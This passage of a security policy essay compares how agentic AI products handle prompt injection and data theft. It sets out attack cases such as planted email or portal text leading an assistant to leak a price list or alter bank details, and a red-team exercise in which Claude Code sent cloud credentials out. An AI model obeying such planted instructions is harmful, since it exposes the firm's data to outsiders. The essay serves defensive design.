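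University of Washington researchers give a reason for caution about such agents in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They stole data from one site through another in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. They also found that Chrome with Gemini met the preconditions for the same attack if an injection succeeded, but did not report a theft there. Google (2025) announced that Gemini in Chrome, the assistant surrounding the agent, would be on by default for Workspace business customers unless an administrator had already disabled it.

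Microsoft made the opposite choice in Windows. Copilot Actions, an agent that organises files and clicks and types in a user's applications, needs a setting that is off by default. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that the agent has its own account and a separate workspace, which limit what it can see and change. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn the setting on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

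That page, last updated in December 2025, describes a preview for testers in which an agent can request access to six folders, including Documents and Downloads. Windows asks for consent by default, and the user can allow or refuse access to the six folders for each agent. Documents often holds private data and Downloads often holds files from strangers, so one click could provide two of the three conditions for data theft.

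In Claude Code, the operating system can enforce a sandbox around the shell commands that Claude runs. Commands can write only to the project folder and a few other places, and the list of internet domains they can reach starts empty. A relay outside the sandbox checks each domain name against the list before looking it up, which should prevent the kind of leak that Check Point found in ChatGPT. Docker and most database connections don't work inside the sandbox.

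Anthropic leaves this sandbox off by default. If a user turns it on but it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless another setting forbids this. Claude's own file and web tools, and any MCP servers, run outside the sandbox. By default, sandboxed commands can read most files on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic documents all these gaps, and administrators can require the sandbox and close several of the gaps.

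Both OpenAI and Anthropic leave strong protections optional in widely used products. But Anthropic's Cowork runs code in an isolated virtual machine for every user, because Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. This is good evidence that a provider can make a strict boundary the default in a general office product, even though one address on Cowork's list of allowed addresses still let data out.

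### The firm's assistant, configured twice

In the strict configuration, the assistant can read mail, shared files and the supplier portal, but the texting tool, live browsing, memory and the finance agent are off. Once it has read anything an outsider could have written, it can only answer on the screen or draft a message, and an employee has to approve the exact text and recipient. In the permissive configuration everything is on, and approving a tool once allows all later uses.

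| Task | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Find what a supplier wrote about delivery dates | Works | Works |
| Analyse the price list in the sandbox | Works, but can't download extra software | Works |
| Reply to a supplier | Employee approves the exact message | Assistant sends it |
| Check a supplier's website | Stored copy, possibly out of date | Live page |
| Text a driver when the portal shows a delay | Lost | Works |
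| Update supplier records from emailed forms | Lost | Works |
| Remember how an employee likes reports laid out | Lost | Works |

Under the strict configuration, the assistant can still do most of its reading and drafting, but it can no longer work unattended. This configuration stops most of the thefts described so far.

| Attack | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant put the price list in an image address | Fails if the provider has closed every channel | Can succeed if the display has a gap |
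| Text in the portal makes the assistant text the price list to a stranger | Fails, because the tool is off | Can succeed |
| An emailed form changes a supplier's bank account number | Fails, because the assistant can't edit records | Can succeed even if the model obeys no planted instruction |
| A planted instruction stays in memory for a later session | Fails | Can succeed |
| An email puts a false delivery date into a summary | Can succeed | Can succeed |
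| A confidential figure slips into a reply | Can succeed if the employee overlooks it | Can succeed, and nobody checks |

An outsider can also attack through the employee. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repeats. A defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes can't detect this attack, because the user supplied the instruction. In the strict configuration, closed channels would still stop the theft unless the employee also approved the message.

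The firm could recover some lost tasks without adopting the whole permissive configuration. For example, a narrower texting tool could send one of three fixed messages to drivers' numbers the firm has entered in advance. Text planted in the portal might then trigger a false delay notice, but it couldn't cause the tool to send the price list to a stranger.

### Whether people would leave strict defaults on

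Critics can object that people will turn off any default that gets in their way. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, which originally asked programmers to approve most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning people may stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users later approved 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably safe.

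In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the research company running the study replaced the text of one approval request during a coding task with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers weren't risking their own projects. Programmers protecting their own work might be more careful. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more attentive. It's also hard to explain the decline over a session by low stakes alone, because the stakes were just as low at the beginning.

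Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips approval or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval checks off.

This is strong evidence against defaults that constantly ask for approval, but much weaker evidence against defaults that enforce a limit without asking. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced approval requests by 84% because Claude could work freely inside fixed limits. People may still switch off a sandbox that breaks their tools, so exceptions should be easy to make but narrow. For example, with sandboxing on, auto mode can let a single command reach extra addresses, and that access ends when the command finishes.

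A provider can also put the setting where a busy employee can't change it. In the firm of 500, the owner of the risk could decide whether to add an address, and the employee would only have to ask. But if answers usually take a week, employees will probably switch to an assistant the firm hasn't checked.

Approval can still work if the assistant asks for it only on a few important decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, but the difference suggests that they read the plans. An employee can also judge a message to a supplier more easily than a long shell command. The strict configuration therefore asks for approval only before something leaves the firm.

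A classifier could replace some approvals, but it can't provide a guarantee. In an earlier Anthropic test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

### A contract between provider and integrator

The two lists fit together if the provider guarantees specific properties under stated conditions, and the integrator checks that those conditions hold. For the firm of 500, the main terms might look like this:

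| The provider guarantees that | The firm checks that |
|---|---|
| Outsiders' text can't make the assistant send private data out while it prepares an answer for the screen | It has marked every folder, calendar and portal that outsiders can write to, and nobody has added an unapproved tool |
| The assistant sends only the exact message an employee approved, to the recipient shown | Approval is still required, and employees know what each recipient may see |
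| The assistant opens only what the signed-in user may open | Permissions match people's current jobs |
| Code in the sandbox reaches only the listed addresses and functions | It has added only addresses and functions that it trusts with its data |

The first guarantee would have the same limits as Dongol's theorem, including the assumption that attackers can't measure timing. The provider would have to state these limits and secure the parts of the system it controls. It could make the firm responsible only for conditions the firm can check. Most customers have no practical way to confirm that the sandbox blocks name lookups, for example, so the provider would have to ensure that it does.

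The contract would also make responsibility clearer after a theft. EchoLeak would have been Microsoft's failure under these terms, because no customer's settings could have prevented it. If the firm let a supplier upload to a folder still marked as internal, and an instruction in an invoice then caused a theft, the firm would be responsible. The provider would share responsibility if the product offered no way to mark the folder.

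Parts of such a contract already exist. Microsoft says it will defend the boundaries of the Windows agent workspace under its existing criteria for security fixes, which suggests it would treat a way past those boundaries as a flaw to fix. ServiceNow, by contrast, called its agents' behaviour intended. Google offers up to $20,000 for demonstrated breaches of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent. OpenAI's advice about apps with write access resembles a condition for the customer to check, but OpenAI attaches no guarantee to it.

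A firm of 500 people can't negotiate such terms with a large provider, but it wouldn't need to, because the guarantees are the same for every customer. The provider could publish one version and supply a simple way to check each condition. Anthropic already gives Claude Code users a set of harmless commands to confirm that the sandbox works.

The contract shouldn't guarantee resistance to prompt injection, because a developer can only measure how often a model fails. The provider could publish that rate separately, with details of the test. The firm would still have to check important facts in the assistant's answers, such as a delivery date or a bank account number.

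When the firm changes something, the person there who is responsible for the risk would recheck the conditions. For example, if a supplier is allowed to upload to a folder, the firm would mark the folder as untrusted to keep the guarantee, but the assistant could then do less after reading files there. When the provider changes the model or adds a feature, it would have to say which guarantees it has retested and whether any condition has changed.
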